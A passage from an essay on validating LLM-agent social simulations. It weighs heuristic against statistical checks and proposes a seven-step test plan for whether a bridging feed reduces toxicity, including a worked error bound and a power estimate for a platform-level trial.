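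Supporters of informal checks can reply that a statistical guarantee requires human answers to the question, which researchers don't have for a new situation. Jessica Hullman wrote in a May 2025 blog post that "for brand new scenarios we're stuck with heuristic approaches". Where human answers do exist, simulation may add little. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Supporters can therefore argue that requiring guarantees would rule out simulation in new situations, where researchers have no alternative, and allow it only where they already have human answers and need it less.

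An informal check doesn't become more reliable just because nothing better is available, but researchers can call the result a conjecture. Exploration can also waste money on human studies of false leads, and it can leave researchers believing they have considered every possibility when they have considered only those the model tends to produce.

When there is no ground truth, Hullman and colleagues seem right about what researchers can claim, and Anthis and colleagues seem right about what is worth trying. Both groups suggest ways to test how well exploratory simulation works. Anthis and colleagues want researchers to register simulated predictions publicly before collecting human data, and Hullman and colleagues want laboratories to report how they used simulations alongside the final human results. Comparing a few hundred predictions in one field with the human results would show how often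 simulations in that field are right.

### A test plan for the bridging feed

Suppose researchers want to claim that a bridging feed makes conversation less toxic than a feed that ranks everyone's posts by likes and comments. The cheapest tests should come first, so that a bad simulation fails early:

| Step | Test | Result that would stop the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Write down the claim, its intended use and the smallest difference that would matter | Nobody can say what result would count against the claim |
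| 2 | Check the code, and remove instructions that encourage hostility or agreement | The feeds differ only when the instructions are there |
| 3 | Rerun the simulation many times with reworded prompts and different models | The less toxic feed depends on the wording or the model |
| 4 | Show agents real posts from after the model's knowledge cutoff, and compare their replies with those of real users | Agents are so much too polite to opponents that the error could explain the whole difference between the feeds |
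| 5 | Compare how much hostility varies among agents and among real users, then add the missing hostile users | The bridging feed loses its advantage |
| 6 | Simulate two feeds that already exist, and compare several patterns with real data | The simulation gets the direction of a known difference between them wrong |
| 7 | Predict the result of a trial on small platforms with real users, then run it | The trial clearly contradicts the prediction |

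For step 2, *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) is a useful example. Its prompts do not presuppose an outcome, and the agents are never told that they are in an experiment. It also includes a version calibrated to human population statistics.

The limit in step 4 can be worked out from the results of Törnberg and colleagues. Compared with the feed of all users' posts, the bridging feed raised the share of comments that crossed party lines from 15% to about 67% and lowered toxicity by 0.06. Suppose the agents' comments to their own side are realistic, but those to opponents are too mild by an amount e. If toxicity is an average over comments, the simulation understates it by 0.15e under the first feed and 0.67e under the second. The bridging feed's advantage of 0.06 disappears when

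0.67e − 0.15e = 0.06

which gives an e of about 0.12. If the agents are equally too mild towards both sides, the error cancels out, so researchers should measure the difference between the two errors. They can do this with a test like that of Schwager and colleagues, who compared simulated comments with what the same users had written, but they would need to compare toxicity as well as meaning.

Real replies to opponents are an imperfect guide because the people who argue with opponents today may be unusually angry, whereas a bridging feed would also draw in calmer users. Passing step 4 makes the claim more credible but does not prove it. If the simulation fails narrowly, researchers should look more closely at who wrote the real replies.

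Step 5 matters because a few very hostile users can start arguments that others join. In step 6, the patterns should include how often people reply to opponents, how toxicity is distributed among users, and how both change after major news. Matching only the platform's average toxicity is not enough, because too many mechanisms could produce it.

In step 7, the researchers should randomly assign whole platforms to a feed, so twenty platforms with 50 people each would give only 20 independent results. With ten platforms per feed, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between feeds of about 1.3 times the standard deviation across platforms. It could easily miss a smaller effect, so if the result is close to zero, the researchers should test more platforms before rejecting the claim.

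If the simulation passes the first six steps, the researchers can say that the bridging feed is worth a human trial. If it also passes the seventh, they have evidence about small platforms over the length of the trial. They would need results from introducing the feed gradually, starting with communities that have little contact with the rest of the platform, before telling a company how far toxicity would fall across its whole network.
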